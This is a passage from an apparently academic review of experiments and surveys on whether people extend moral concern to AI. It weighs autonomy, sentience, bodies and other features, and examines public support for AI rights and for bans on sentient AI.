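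This pattern partly supports the two-source view, because a machine that acts for itself gained moral standing even when participants had read that it felt nothing. It does not fit a version in which the effects of the two sources add together. People may be applying something like a threshold, so that an AI with any sign of a mind receives some moral concern and further signs add little. Alternatively, a single story may shift opinions about robots in general only a limited amount.

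The experiments also had no neutral group that read only about Corion's calculations. Every participant who was not told that Corion had a capacity instead read a list of things it could not do, such as "cannot turn themselves on ever". The descriptions of autonomy and sentience may therefore have raised concern, or the denials may have lowered it.

Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, although only slightly in Experiment 4 (*p* = 0.043). Sentience did so in Experiment 2 but not in the later experiments. Support for bans rose with sentience in Experiment 2, fell with it in Experiment 3, and did not change in Experiment 4. Autonomy thus made people both more wary of AI and more willing to grant it fair treatment. If perceived threat lowers moral standing, as the harmfulness account implies, the effect here was too small to cancel the gain.

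### Why the headline averages favour sentience

Pauketat and colleagues pooled their four experiments and concluded that sentience changed people's reactions more than autonomy did (average *d* of 0.90 versus 0.70). Those averages cover 42 effects on all seven outcomes, most of which do not measure moral concern.

Two of the seven ratings, perceived autonomy and perceived sentience, check whether participants took in what they had just read. The effects on these ratings are very large (*d* of 3.20 and 2.91 in the first two experiments). The researchers got a consistent result when they left out both ratings, but that analysis still included mind perception. The mind perception scale asks about feelings as well as thinking, and its scores correlated between 0.84 and 0.89 with perceived sentience, so it largely repeats the sentience check. The autonomy description raised mind perception by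 a *d* of 1.47 in Experiment 1, and the sentience description raised it by 2.14 in Experiment 2.

In the first two experiments, the sentience description had a larger mean effect than the autonomy description across all seven outcomes (*d* = 1.12 versus 1.02). Across the two moral outcomes alone, the autonomy description had the larger mean effect (*d* = 0.39 versus 0.25).

In the sample-weighted averages over all four experiments, sentience had slightly larger effects than independence on the moral outcomes, at about 0.31 against 0.26 for moral treatment and 0.25 against 0.18 for scope of justice. These gaps of 0.05 to 0.07 are much smaller than the headline gap of 0.20. The headline result shows that describing an AI as having feelings changes how people see its mind more than describing it as independent does, but the two descriptions had similar effects on moral concern.

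### Each description also changes the other impression

Describing a machine as autonomous might raise moral concern because it leads people to think the machine can feel. In Experiment 1, the autonomy description raised perceived sentience by about 30 points (*d* = 1.30), although participants read nothing about feelings. In Experiment 2, the sentience description also raised perceived autonomy, by about 37 points (*d* = 1.64).

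Experiments 3 and 4 dealt with much of this problem by telling people about both capacities. In Experiment 4, the autonomy description still raised perceived sentience, but only by a *d* of about 0.24, roughly a tenth of the sentience description's effect. Yet for a Corion with neither capacity, adding autonomy raised moral treatment about nine-tenths as much as adding sentience did. If concern rose in step with perceived feeling, autonomy should have raised moral treatment only about a tenth as much.

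Pauketat and colleagues give perceived sentience a larger role. They ran exploratory path analyses, which estimate how much of an effect passes through an intermediate rating, and concluded that perceived sentience explained moral responses. These analyses are weaker evidence than the experiments because the researchers randomly assigned the descriptions but not the ratings. Participants also all rated Corion's mind before answering the moral questions, which may have encouraged them to connect the two.

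The path analyses could still be right if concern rises steeply at the first hint of feeling and then levels off. Participants who suspect that an independent Corion might feel a little could then be nearly as protective as those who have read that it feels a great deal. Testing this would require descriptions with several degrees of feeling, but the descriptions of Corion had only two, unlimited sensing and none.

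People may also object to mistreating an AI for reasons that have little to do with its mind. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) reports that many participants who were reluctant to harm an AI said that doing so was "just wrong", showed bad character, or suggested a tendency to harm others. Such reasons could explain some concern for a Corion that feels nothing, but not why people were more concerned when it was autonomous.

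### When people resist the description

Participants may not believe an experimenter who says that a machine feels, and they may have motives for doubting it. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) studied reactions to imaginary robots that look and behave exactly like humans in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*. In interviews, most participants preferred a human even after being assured that the robot would be indistinguishable in every way. Many eventually gave biology as the reason, and they thought that robots lack consciousness, a soul and empathy.

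Six experiments followed, mostly about robots in jobs such as customer service, where it should hardly matter whether the worker is alive. In the fourth, people felt more comfortable with the robots after the researchers presented the robots as capable of consciousness, although worries about what makes humans distinctive remained. Feeling comfortable with a robot doesn't imply moral concern for it, since someone can feel at ease with a waiter and care little about the waiter's welfare.

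In the sixth experiment, which did measure moral concern, participants thought robots were less able to understand that they were being harmed, and showed less moral concern for them, when De Freitas and colleagues presented the robots as workers in hazardous environments. The researchers propose cognitive dissonance as the explanation. This is the discomfort of acting against one's own values, and people can ease it by deciding that a robot in a dangerous job does not understand the danger. De Freitas and colleagues compare this with a finding that people consider kangaroos less capable of suffering when they hear kangaroos called food animals.

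Moral concern and perceived capacity fell together in this study, as accounts based on feeling predict, but both drops began with the robot's job. Understanding harm involves thinking as well as feeling, so the result cannot show which matters more. It also complicates the robot dilemma, because people have a motive to play down the capacities of a robot that exists to take risks in place of humans.

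### Autonomy is not intelligence

Corion did the same calculations and searches in every version of the story. The autonomy description changed who decided what Corion did next, but not how well Corion did it. Pauketat and colleagues give a robot vacuum cleaner as an example of an autonomous machine, though it is not intelligent. The experiments therefore show that acting for itself can raise concern for a machine about as much as feeling does, but they do not show whether intelligence also raises concern.

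Participants may nevertheless have thought the autonomous Corion more intelligent. It abandoned its calculations, apparently out of curiosity, and Pauketat and colleagues cite earlier research in which autonomy made an AI seem more competent. (In the same research, autonomy made an AI seem less able to feel pain and pleasure, the opposite of the result for Corion.) The closest question to a rating of intelligence was about analytical thinking, and the researchers averaged the answers with those to questions about feelings.

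The description of sentience also involved some thinking, since Pauketat and colleagues based it on information processing as well as sensory perception, feelings, emotions and moods. When 100 people in one of the pilot studies ranked the capacities that make up sentience, they included human-like intelligence, free will and self-awareness alongside pain and pleasure. Many participants probably assumed that a sentient Corion was also intelligent. The story about the breeze describes pleasure and contentment, so it tests concern for a machine that can enjoy things more directly than concern for one that can suffer.

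A direct test would describe an assistant as either very good or poor at thinking, and as either able or unable to suffer, while keeping constant who sets its goals. It would also include a group that reads nothing about either capacity. Pauketat and colleagues call for research on how autonomy and sentience interact with other capacities, including intelligence. The closest existing experiments on intelligence concern aliens and pigs. For machines, the main alternative is to vary many features at once, as in *Features of moral consideration for artificial intelligences*, where 1,163 people judged artificial entities that differed in 11 ways.

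## Ratings of real machines and comparisons of design features

Corion was fictional, so participants knew only what the researchers told them about it. A real machine's body or lack of one, its job and its reputation could each affect moral concern. The 2007 survey of 13 characters included only one machine. Ladak and colleagues compared 14 existing AI systems with 12 other entities, ranging from a rock to an adult human.

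### Fourteen AI systems and twelve other entities

The participants were 975 American adults, matched to the national population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant saw 13 of the 26 entities, chosen at random, with a picture and a two-sentence description of each. The AI systems included the chatbots ChatGPT and Replika, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, Tesla's Full Self-Driving car, the humanoid robot Sophia and the four-legged robot Spot. They also included Jennie, a robot puppy that provides companionship and emotional support; AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi; and Cicero, which plays Diplomacy, a strategy game that involves negotiation and deception.

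Participants answered two questions on each of four topics, using scales from 0 to 100. An entity's score on each topic was the average of the two answers.

| Score | What the two questions asked |
|---|---|
| Agency | Can it make plans and work towards goals? Can it exercise self-control? |
| Experience | Can it experience physical or emotional pain? Can it experience physical or emotional pleasure? |
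| Moral agency | How wrong would it be for it to harm a person? Would it deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome? |
| Moral patiency | How wrong would it be to harm it? Does it deserve to be treated with moral concern? |

The experience questions ask about pain directly, but no question asks about intelligence, and planning is the closest substitute.

Participants thought the AI systems could feel very little. Average experience scores ranged from 4.86 for Roomba to 16.87 for Jennie, and ChatGPT's was about the same as a rock's. Agency scores were higher and varied more, from 21.85 for Jennie to 39.42 for Cicero. Moral patiency scores ranged from 18.41 for Roomba to 35.92 for Jennie. Even Jennie scored well below an ant on both experience and moral patiency.

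### How much perceived mind explains

Ladak and colleagues used regression, a method that estimates how much one score changes, on average, when another rises by one point and everything else in the equation stays the same. Their equation for the 14 AI systems is:

predicted moral patiency = 17.17 + 0.20 × agency + 0.43 × experience

A one-point increase in experience is therefore associated with more than twice as large an increase in patiency as a one-point increase in agency. This agrees with the 2007 survey, although agency is clearly related to patiency too.

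The equation predicts a concern score of about 28.8 for Jennie (17.17 + 0.20 × 21.85 + 0.43 × 16.87). The actual score was 35.92, so participants showed about seven points more concern for the puppy than their ratings of its mind would predict.

How much perceived mind matters in practice depends on both the coefficients and how much the machines differ. Multiplying each coefficient by the gap between the machines' highest and lowest average scores gives the largest difference that score could produce between two of them.

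| Score | Lowest average | Highest average | Gap | Largest predicted difference in patiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 21.85 (Jennie) | 39.42 (Cicero) | 17.57 | 3.5 |
| Experience | 4.86 (Roomba) | 16.87 (Jennie) | 12.01 | 5.2 |
| Moral patiency (observed) | 18.41 (Roomba) | 35.92 (Jennie) | 17.51 | – |

Jennie had the lowest agency of the 14, so agency cannot explain any of its lead over Roomba. Experience explains about 5.2 points (30%) of the 17.5-point lead, so something else must account for the other 12.

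Across all ratings, agency and experience together explain 18% of the variation in moral patiency. Most of the evidence for the coefficients comes from disagreement between participants about the same machine, because the model gives each machine its own baseline and there were nearly 6,900 ratings of only 14 machines. The equation predicts that somebody who rates a chatbot's experience at 50 will score its moral patiency 21.5 points higher than somebody who rates it at 0. Perceived experience may therefore explain more about why people differ in their concern for the same machine than about why some machines receive more concern than others.

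These results don't show what causes what. Participants answered all eight questions about an entity on the same page, so someone who thought it wrong to kick the puppy may then have rated it as having some feeling to be consistent.

### Cases that do not fit

Cicero's ratings are hard to explain if moral concern depends on perceived thinking. It had the highest agency score, and participants read that it competes with the best human players, but it was rated lower in moral patiency than the chatbots, which had lower agency scores. AlphaZero also had a high agency score and equally low moral patiency. Cicero's description mentions deceptive strategies, which could have made it seem untrustworthy, but AlphaZero's does not.

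Participants gave the self-driving car more moral patiency than Cicero, although it scored about the same on experience and no higher on agency. The car also had the highest moral agency score of any AI system (54.58, about the same as a chimpanzee's). Moral typecasting implies that people who see something as a responsible agent should be less inclined to see it as a victim, but the car ranked among the top four machines on moral patiency.

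Ladak and colleagues suggest that a physical body could explain such cases. The four AI systems rated highest in moral patiency, Jennie, Sophia, Spot and the car, all have bodies. It's easier to picture someone kicking or crushing one of them than injuring Cicero, which has no body. But Roomba also has a body, and it came last. The body may need to resemble an animal's or a person's, which would fit Jennie, Sophia and Spot but not the car.

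The car may have scored well because damaging it could injure passengers or cost its owner a lot of money. Ladak and colleagues acknowledge that two questions cannot fully separate concern for a machine from concern for its owner, although a supplementary analysis suggested that concern for owners was unlikely to explain their results.

The river is a clearer example of the same problem. Participants gave it almost no agency or experience but high moral patiency, far above that of any AI system. Its description said that rivers provide fresh water and support ecosystems, so participants probably had in mind the humans and animals that depend on it. A defender of the dyadic account could say that those humans and animals are the ones who would suffer. Even so, the result shows that people can rate harming something as very wrong without believing that the thing itself can feel.

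An exploratory regression on all 26 entities suggests that machines also start at a disadvantage. With no agency or experience, an AI system has a predicted moral patiency of 14.8, compared with 32.5 for a non-AI entity, though the river and the corporation probably raise the second figure. Each additional point of agency was associated with 0.25 more points of patiency for AI systems and 0.13 for other entities. This fits the two-source view, on which an entity can have some moral standing because it thinks and acts, even if it does not feel.

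### When most people answer zero

A survey of existing machines is a weak test of whether perceived feeling affects moral concern if almost everyone thinks that machines feel nothing. All 14 averages for experience fell in the bottom fifth of the scale. With so little difference between machines, perceived feeling could not explain much of the difference in concern, even if it matters a lot.

An average also doesn't show how ratings varied between people. If nine people in ten answered 0 and the tenth answered 50, the average would be 5, about the same as Roomba's. The estimated effect of experience would then depend on a small minority, who might also differ from everyone else in how much they like robots.

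More recent evidence suggests that most people still answer zero. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, an experiment on legal blame, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans the same kind of questions about the generative AI systems they used in daily life. Two thirds (66%) gave the lowest possible answer for both pain and pleasure.

Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025), in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, found a similar pattern with a robot in a story. They told 156 American adults that someone had pushed Drew to the ground and that someone had called him a mean name. Drew was a boy, a robot or a toy bear, depending on the group. On a scale from 0 to 3, the robot scored far higher than the bear on agency (1.79 versus 0.35) but about the same on experience (0.34 versus 0.29). Participants also thought the robot was hurt no more than the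 bear (0.76 versus 0.86), and rated the boy's hurt at 2.27.

In this study, people who attributed more feeling to Drew thought he was hurt more, and their ratings of his agency made no significant difference. This is close to what the dyadic account predicts, but the test is weak because asking whether a push hurt Drew is nearly the same as asking whether Drew can feel pain. Opinions about punishment were less clear-cut. Participants thought people who mistreated the robot deserved only slightly less punishment than those who mistreated the boy (a gap of 0.37), while the gap between the bear and the boy was 0.93. The robot and the bear seemed equally unable to feel, so something else must have mattered, perhaps the robot's apparent agency or its price.

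### How a conjoint experiment works

Real machines differ in many ways at once. Jennie is soft, looks like a puppy, has a social purpose and seems to feel a little, and ratings alone cannot separate the effects of these features. A conjoint experiment can, because it describes imaginary products or people by a list of features and sets each feature at random. Market researchers use the method to measure, for example, how much a phone's price and battery life affect what people buy.

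Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, studied moral concern through paired comparisons. They told 1,163 Americans that "artificial beings" included robots, problem-solving programs and virtual copies of human brains, whether they exist now or might in the future. Each participant then saw 13 pairs of such beings and chose the one in each pair that it would be more morally wrong to harm. This produced 30,238 descriptions in total.

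The experiment covered 11 features, but each participant saw only seven to keep the task manageable. Most features had three levels: "not at all", "somewhat" and "to a great extent". For example, a participant might choose between a cooperative being that has no body and never expresses emotions, and an uncooperative one that has a human-like body and often expresses them.

Ladak, Harris and Anthis found that participants chose beings that expressed emotions to a great extent 22.1 percentage points more often than beings that expressed none. Since exactly half of all descriptions were chosen, the rates were about 61% and 39%. As in a vignette experiment, the descriptions were randomized, so the emotions must be the reason for the difference.

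This figure, called the average marginal component effect, is averaged over all combinations of the other features. It measures a feature's relative importance, not how much people care about artificial beings in general.

### Eleven features compared

The table gives the effects in percentage points. The labels in the second column follow the 2007 survey where it included a similar capacity, so moral judgement, emotion recognition and language count as thinking. Autonomy, which does not require intelligence, counts as neither.

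| Feature | What it signals | "Somewhat" compared with "not at all" | "To a great extent" compared with "not at all" | "To a great extent" compared with "somewhat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement | Thinking | 11.3 | 23.7 | 12.4 |
| Emotion expression | Feeling | 10.1 | 22.1 | 12.0 |
| Emotion recognition | Thinking | 10.9 | 18.4 | 7.5 |
| Cooperation with humans | Neither | 9.9 | 17.6 | 7.7 |
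| Body: robot-like, then human-like, compared with none | Neither | 6.6 | 15.9 | 9.3 |
| Avoiding damage | Feeling | 6.7 | 12.2 | 5.5 |
| Human language | Thinking | 7.0 | 11.3 | 4.3 |
| Autonomy | Neither | 6.2 | 10.6 | 4.4 |
| Complexity of its program | Thinking | 5.5 | 9.1 | 3.6 |
| Intelligence | Thinking | – | – | 8.4 |

The eleventh feature was the being's purpose. Participants chose beings made for social companionship 8 to 12 percentage points more often than those made for business, entertainment or scientific experiments.

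All 11 features raised concern. Moral judgement and emotion expression had the largest effects, which did not differ significantly from each other but were both significantly larger than that of emotion recognition, the next largest. Emotion recognition, cooperation and a human-like body formed a middle group. These three ranked above every feature lower in the table except intelligence, which the researchers left out of the ranking.

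Emotion expression and damage avoidance both signal feeling. Emotion expression nearly came first, but damage avoidance came well behind moral judgement and emotion recognition, which suggests that concern does not follow feeling alone. Ladak, Harris and Anthis, in *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, an earlier version of the paper, had expected damage avoidance to have a strong effect because it suggests pain. They think the wording may explain the result. The descriptions covered only behaviour and did not claim that any being had an inner life, and a machine can avoid damage without feeling anything, as a car does when it brakes automatically before a wall.

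Intelligence mattered more than its place at the bottom of the table suggests. The experiment had no "not at all" level for intelligence, because several other features require at least some of it, so only the last column allows a fair comparison. In that column, the effect of intelligence (8.4 points) was larger than that of emotion recognition, cooperation or damage avoidance, and 70% as large as that of emotion expression. Intelligence may also matter more to people who think that harming an artificial being can be wrong, though this difference was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests.

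Other evidence on intelligence is mixed. Ladak, Harris and Anthis cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019) in which describing robots as able to feel raised their moral standing, but describing them as able to think and reflect did not. The earlier version of the paper suggests that the results may differ partly because a conjoint task is abstract and arouses little empathy. It draws on Sytsma and Machery's finding that agency matters more in abstract cases.

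### Why good intentions might matter

Ladak, Harris and Anthis conclude that a human-like body and prosocial behaviour, meaning behaviour that helps or shows regard for others, had the strongest effects. They count moral judgement, emotion expression, emotion recognition and cooperation as prosocial. Including emotion expression is doubtful, because a robot that screams when somebody hits it expresses emotion but does nothing for anyone else. Emotion expression is also the clearest sign of feeling in the experiment, so counting it as prosocial makes feeling look less important than the results suggest. The other three features had large effects of their own, which still need explaining.

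The researchers propose that people see AI as a threat to their jobs, their sense of being special and even their survival, and so care about an artificial being only if it seems to mean well. This resembles the harmfulness account, under which a hostile disposition lowers a creature's moral standing.

If fear were the reason, however, good intentions should matter most for beings that seem powerful, so a cooperative disposition should make more difference for a highly autonomous being than for one that acts only under human control. The earlier version of the paper tested whether the effect of any feature depended on the others and found no systematic sign that it did. This counts against the explanation but does not rule it out, because such tests need very large samples to detect modest differences. The effects added up, unlike in the last Corion experiment, where a second capacity contributed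 almost nothing. A forced choice may reveal such added effects better, because ratings on a seven-point scale can stop rising once people feel they have been fair enough.

Ladak, Harris and Anthis cite Swiderska and Küster (2020), who found that people attributed more capacity for feeling to robots with benevolent intentions than to robots with neutral or malevolent ones. If the same happened in their own study, cooperation would have had its effect partly by making the beings seem more able to feel.

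### Why a human-like body might matter

A human-like body raised the chance of being chosen by 15.9 points over no body and by 9.3 over a robot-like one. Researchers have often found that human-like bodies make machines seem to have more of a mind. Ladak, Harris and Anthis doubt that this explains their result, because participants also read about other signs of a mind, such as emotion expression. They suggest instead that people are biased in favour of things that resemble humans.

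Their argument is weaker than it seems because the experiment did not ask participants how much feeling or intelligence they saw in each being. It therefore cannot show that a body matters apart from the mind people infer from it. Each participant saw only seven of the features, and none of the features settled whether a being could feel. Someone who read that a being "somewhat" expresses emotions could still have thought those emotions more genuine in a human-like body than in a program without one.

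The two versions of the paper interpret the same figures differently. The earlier one concludes that people care about whatever seems human in mind, appearance or behaviour. It uses a distinction between traits that people regard as central to human nature, such as emotion and warmth, and traits that separate humans from other animals, such as language and higher reasoning. Features of the first kind mostly had larger effects. Moral judgement also had a large effect, but it could belong to either kind, and it supports this interpretation only if it belongs to the first. In a follow-up, the researchers asked 20 new participants to explain their choices, and almost half mentioned features that made a being seem more human.

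*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) takes the experiment as support for a relational view like Coeckelbergh's, in which people respond to behaviour and relationships rather than verified consciousness. But the descriptions deliberately left out consciousness, so participants had no information about it to respond to. The paper also lists autonomy among the four features that drive concern, although autonomy was in the weakest group.

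The features people say are important are not always the ones that affect their choices. In a preliminary study, participants rated 24 features for importance. They ranked cooperation first, moral judgement second and language fourth, yet language was among the features with the weakest effects in the main experiment.

The forced choice also means the experiment may have measured something other than concern. Participants who thought that harming an artificial being could never be wrong still had to choose one of each pair. Apart from intelligence, the features affected their choices in much the same way as everyone else's. These participants may have chosen the being that seemed more human or more likeable, without believing that either could be wronged.

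## Surveys on legal and moral protection for AI

Unlike the conjoint experiment, opinion surveys let people say that nobody can wrong a machine. They also show who supports protection for AI, and whether support is higher among people who think machines have feelings.

Headlines often merge three different opinions: that some AI can already feel, that AI would deserve protection if it could feel, and that AI deserves protection now. Someone can hold the second opinion without holding the other two. Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies attitudes to AI, says in one summary that 20% of people think some AIs are already sentient and that 71% agree that sentient AIs "deserve to be treated with respect". The 71% figure is about sentient AIs, so it doesn't show that most people want respect for the AI they use today.

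### Who thinks that AI already feels

These figures come from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the institute began in 2021. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) describe one wave in 2021 and two in 2023, with 3,500 American adults in total. Survey companies such as Ipsos recruit the respondents to match the census in age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the results of a further wave, which 1,099 people answered in November and December 2024.

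| Question (late 2024) | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do sentient robots or AIs exist? | 17% | 45% | 38% |
| Are sentient robots or AIs possible? | 35% | 25% | 40% |

The share who thought that sentient AI existed, 17%, was slightly below the 20% in 2023, though sampling error could explain the difference. In 2023, 10% thought that ChatGPT was sentient. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions another survey wave in 2025 but gives no results.

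In late 2024 the researchers also gave the survey to 1,510 people on Prolific, the website that supplied participants for the Corion experiments. Of these, 11% thought that sentient AI existed and 64% thought that it did not. The Prolific participants were more likely to have had a conversation with a robot or AI (64%, compared with 29% of the census-matched sample), and they showed less moral concern for AI. Differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience of AI explained only about 4% of that gap in concern. Experiments on Prolific can still show whether a description raises concern, but they may understate how much concern the public has.

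In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They asked for probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers about subjective experience, which includes perceiving things as well as feeling pleasure and pain.

| Probability that some AI has subjective experience (median answer) | Public | AI researchers |
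|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| By 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Never | 25% | 10% |

The mean answers for 2024 were 16% for the public and 12% for the researchers, much higher than the medians, because most people gave probabilities near zero and a minority gave high ones. Ratings of real machines followed the same pattern.

Most of the public also thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. No more than half of the researchers thought this of any such task. Many people may therefore take impressive performance as a sign of feeling. But if an AI wrote novels, they might just as well conclude that writing novels doesn't require feeling.

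### What people would grant an AI that could feel

In the 2023 AIMS survey, 71% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, but only 38% supported legal rights for them. These percentages include people who "somewhat agree" and exclude those with no opinion, so the shares of all respondents are lower. Legal rights would limit what owners and companies may do far more than respect would.

Dreksler and colleagues asked members of the public and researchers to imagine an AI that they were confident had subjective experience. Strong majorities of both groups thought it should have responsibilities, such as behaving honestly and answering for its actions. More people agreed than disagreed that it should receive respect, legal protection and the kind of care people give to pets. Both groups were least willing to grant it autonomy, civil and political rights such as voting, or "computing rights" such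 as energy and updates, though 49% of the public and 35% of the researchers supported computing rights. Opinion was split on whether to protect the AI's welfare for its own sake, the question that comes closest to measuring moral concern.

Martínez and Winter (2021), in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,061 American adults about legal rights for nine groups, including sentient AI, animals, corporations and people of the far future. About a third would give sentient AI legal personhood, or standing to bring a lawsuit, in at least some cases, the lowest share for any of the groups. Respondents also wanted less legal protection for sentient AI than for every other group except corporations.

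In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020), Lima, Kim and colleagues asked 1,270 people online about 11 rights that future AI and robots might have. Participants opposed most of the rights but favoured protection from cruelty. Pauketat and Anthis report in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (2022) that, in the same study, describing an AI as fully autonomous raised support for some other rights, such as holding assets. This agrees with the Corion experiments, where autonomy could raise concern without any mention of feeling.

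### The trouble with "if an AI were sentient"

Results like the 71% cannot show that people support protecting a machine because it feels. Every respondent is asked about an AI that feels, and none is asked the same question about an AI that does not. The share who would say that an unfeeling AI deserves respect could be 65% or 10%, and the 71% is compatible with either.

Question wording can also encourage agreement. Mentioning sentience just before respect suggests that the two belong together, and respondents tend to look for the point of a question. People who think that sentient AI will never exist can agree that it would deserve respect without giving anything up.

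The same difficulty can arise without the word "sentient". One of the policy statements that Lima and colleagues devised reads "No cruel punishment or treatment should be inflicted on completely autonomous robots/AI". It describes the robots and AI as autonomous without mentioning feeling, but "cruel" already implies that the victim can suffer and that the act is wrong, so people who agree with the statement may be agreeing only that cruelty is bad.

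Conditional questions are more informative when they ask about several beings under the same condition. Respondents in these surveys would protect animals much more than sentient AI, even though the AI is defined as able to feel. Dreksler and colleagues found that support for protecting an AI with subjective experience was far below support for protecting animals or the environment, and close to support for protecting businesses. Something other than the capacity to feel must explain the difference. It could be biology, familiarity or fear of AI. Respondents may also not fully accept the premise, and answer about the unfeeling machines they know.

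Researchers can avoid building a link between feeling and protection into their questions by randomly assigning people to read about an AI that feels or one that does not, as Pauketat and colleagues did with Corion. A survey without random assignment can ask how much feeling people see in AI, ask separately whether AI deserves protection without making that conditional on feeling, and then check whether the answers are correlated.

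### Support for protection now

Few of these surveys ask whether AI deserves protection today. Pauketat and Anthis came close in a 2021 online survey of 283 Americans recruited through Prolific. Most of their questions were about robots and AI in general and did not specify that the machines were sentient, although their definition included future ones.

| Measure | Average answer | Scale |
|---|---|---|
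| Feelings of current AIs are worth the same as human feelings | 1.92 | 1–7 |
| Feelings of future AIs will be worth the same | 3.15 | 1–7 |
| Willingness to campaign for AI rights | 2.67 | 1–7 |
| Support for policies that protect AI | 2.50 | 1–5 |

All four averages are below the middle of the scale, in a young and politically liberal sample.

Dreksler and colleagues found broad agreement that AI developers should begin implementing safeguards now, with 85% of the public and 68% of the researchers surveyed agreeing. The statement did not specify the risks or who faced them, and many respondents probably had human safety in mind.

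Another question in the same survey suggests why support for protection now is low. Respondents said how confident they would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before granting it at least some moral consideration. The median answer was 67% for the public and 65% for the researchers. The public's median estimate for 2024 was 5%, so a typical respondent would not yet see a reason to give AI moral consideration on this ground. For 2100, the public's median estimate was 60%, still below its threshold, and the researchers' was 70%, just above theirs. These medians may come from different people, so they show only roughly how far opinion would have to move.

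### What predicts support

Pauketat and Anthis studied which kinds of people give AI moral consideration. They measured many attitudes and traits and used regression to see which ones predicted moral consideration. These included substratism, which is prejudice against AIs because they consist of silicon and not living matter, and techno-animism, which is the belief that technology shares in a spirit or life force. The questions about anthropomorphism covered animals such as cheetahs as well as robots.

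The table gives standardised coefficients, which show how many standard deviations an outcome changes when a predictor rises by one standard deviation. "Inclusion" means agreeing that fairness considerations apply to artificial beings. The paper scores the opposite, exclusion, so the table reverses the signs. "Perceived mind" is how much thinking and feeling people expected future AIs to have.

| Predictor | Perceived mind of future AIs | Inclusion |
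|---|---|---|
| Substratism | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| Techno-animism | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Identifying as a science-fiction fan | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Positive emotions towards AI | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Frequency of contact with AI | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Seeing humans and AI as connected | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Anthropomorphism | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Seeing AI as a threat to jobs and safety | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.06 (not significant) |

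Being a science-fiction fan predicted support much better than a general tendency to see minds in things. Pauketat and Anthis added the predictors in groups, so each coefficient is adjusted only for predictors in the same group or an earlier one. Science-fiction identity entered before techno-animism, so its coefficient may partly reflect beliefs that fans and techno-animists share.

Pauketat and Anthis treated perceived mind as a form of moral consideration, an outcome to explain, so it is not among their predictors and their regressions do not allow a direct comparison with science-fiction identity. Perceived mind correlated at 0.58 with inclusion, 0.60 with support for protective policies and 0.53 with willingness to campaign. The correlations for the perceived mind of current AIs were weaker, at 0.41, 0.43 and 0.36 respectively.

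Such correlations could arise because science-fiction fans, for example, both see more mind in AI and want to protect it. The paper reports no test that controls for such factors, but its figures limit how much they can explain. Demographics and contact with AI explained 10% of the variation in perceived mind and 13% of the variation in inclusion. They can therefore account for at most √(0.10 × 0.13), or about 0.11, of the 0.58 correlation, leaving at least 0.47. Dividing this by √(0.90 × 0.87) to adjust for the remaining variation gives a correlation of at least 0.53. The table repeats the calculation with the further predictors that Pauketat and Anthis added.

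| Predictors held constant | Variation explained in perceived mind | Variation explained in inclusion | Lowest possible remaining correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.58 |
| Demographics and contact with AI | 10% | 13% | 0.53 |
| Also general outlook, science-fiction identity and techno-animism | 30% | 45% | 0.34 |
| Also attitudes to technology and AI, including substratism | 42% | 64% | 0.13 |
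| Also emotions towards AI | 44% | 70% | 0.06 |

People who see more mind in future AIs are thus more willing to include them, and demographics, familiarity and general attitudes cannot fully explain this. The last two rows are harder to interpret because they are worst cases, and the true correlations may be well above them. The substratism questions also include the statement "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans", which nearly restates the outcome, so holding it constant removes much of what the analysis is meant to explain.

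The calculation uses a score for perceived mind as a whole, and half the questions behind that score were about thinking. Pauketat and Anthis found that answers about emotion and answers about cognition formed separate groups, but they report correlations only for the two combined. In *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks (2022) surveyed 439 people and found that willingness to grant rights depended on both the cognitive and the affective capacities that people thought robots had or would have. These findings don't show that perceived feeling predicts support better than perceived thinking does.

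Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2025), in *World-making for a future with sentient AI*, used the first two AIMS waves and found that perceived mind, anthropomorphism and political orientation each predicted every forecast they examined. People who expect a future with sentient AI do not necessarily want to protect it.

In the 2021 survey, people aged 18 to 25 averaged 2.68 on the five-point scale of support for protective policies, and those aged 58 to 76 averaged 1.81, although the older group had only 22 members. Martínez and Winter found that liberals were more willing than conservatives to give sentient AI legal protection.

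Pauketat and Anthis let participants donate any part of a two-dollar bonus to organisations that aim to reduce the suffering of nonhumans. Participants gave 29 cents on average, and the amount had no significant correlation with how much mind they saw in current or future AIs. Most donors chose animal charities, so the result is weak evidence about concern for AI.

### Respecting sentient AI and wanting to ban it

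Support for banning the development of sentient AI has risen in each AIMS report, from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. (Sentience Institute's summary of the 2023 results gives 69%, possibly because the survey ran twice that year.) If 71% of people think that sentient AI would deserve respect and 69% want a ban, at least 40% must hold both views, assuming that the same people answered both questions. With the lower figure of 62% for a ban, the minimum is 33%. These minimums are rough because each percentage leaves out people with no opinion. The totals don't show whether people who think AI is already sentient support a ban, because that group is small enough that all of them could oppose it.

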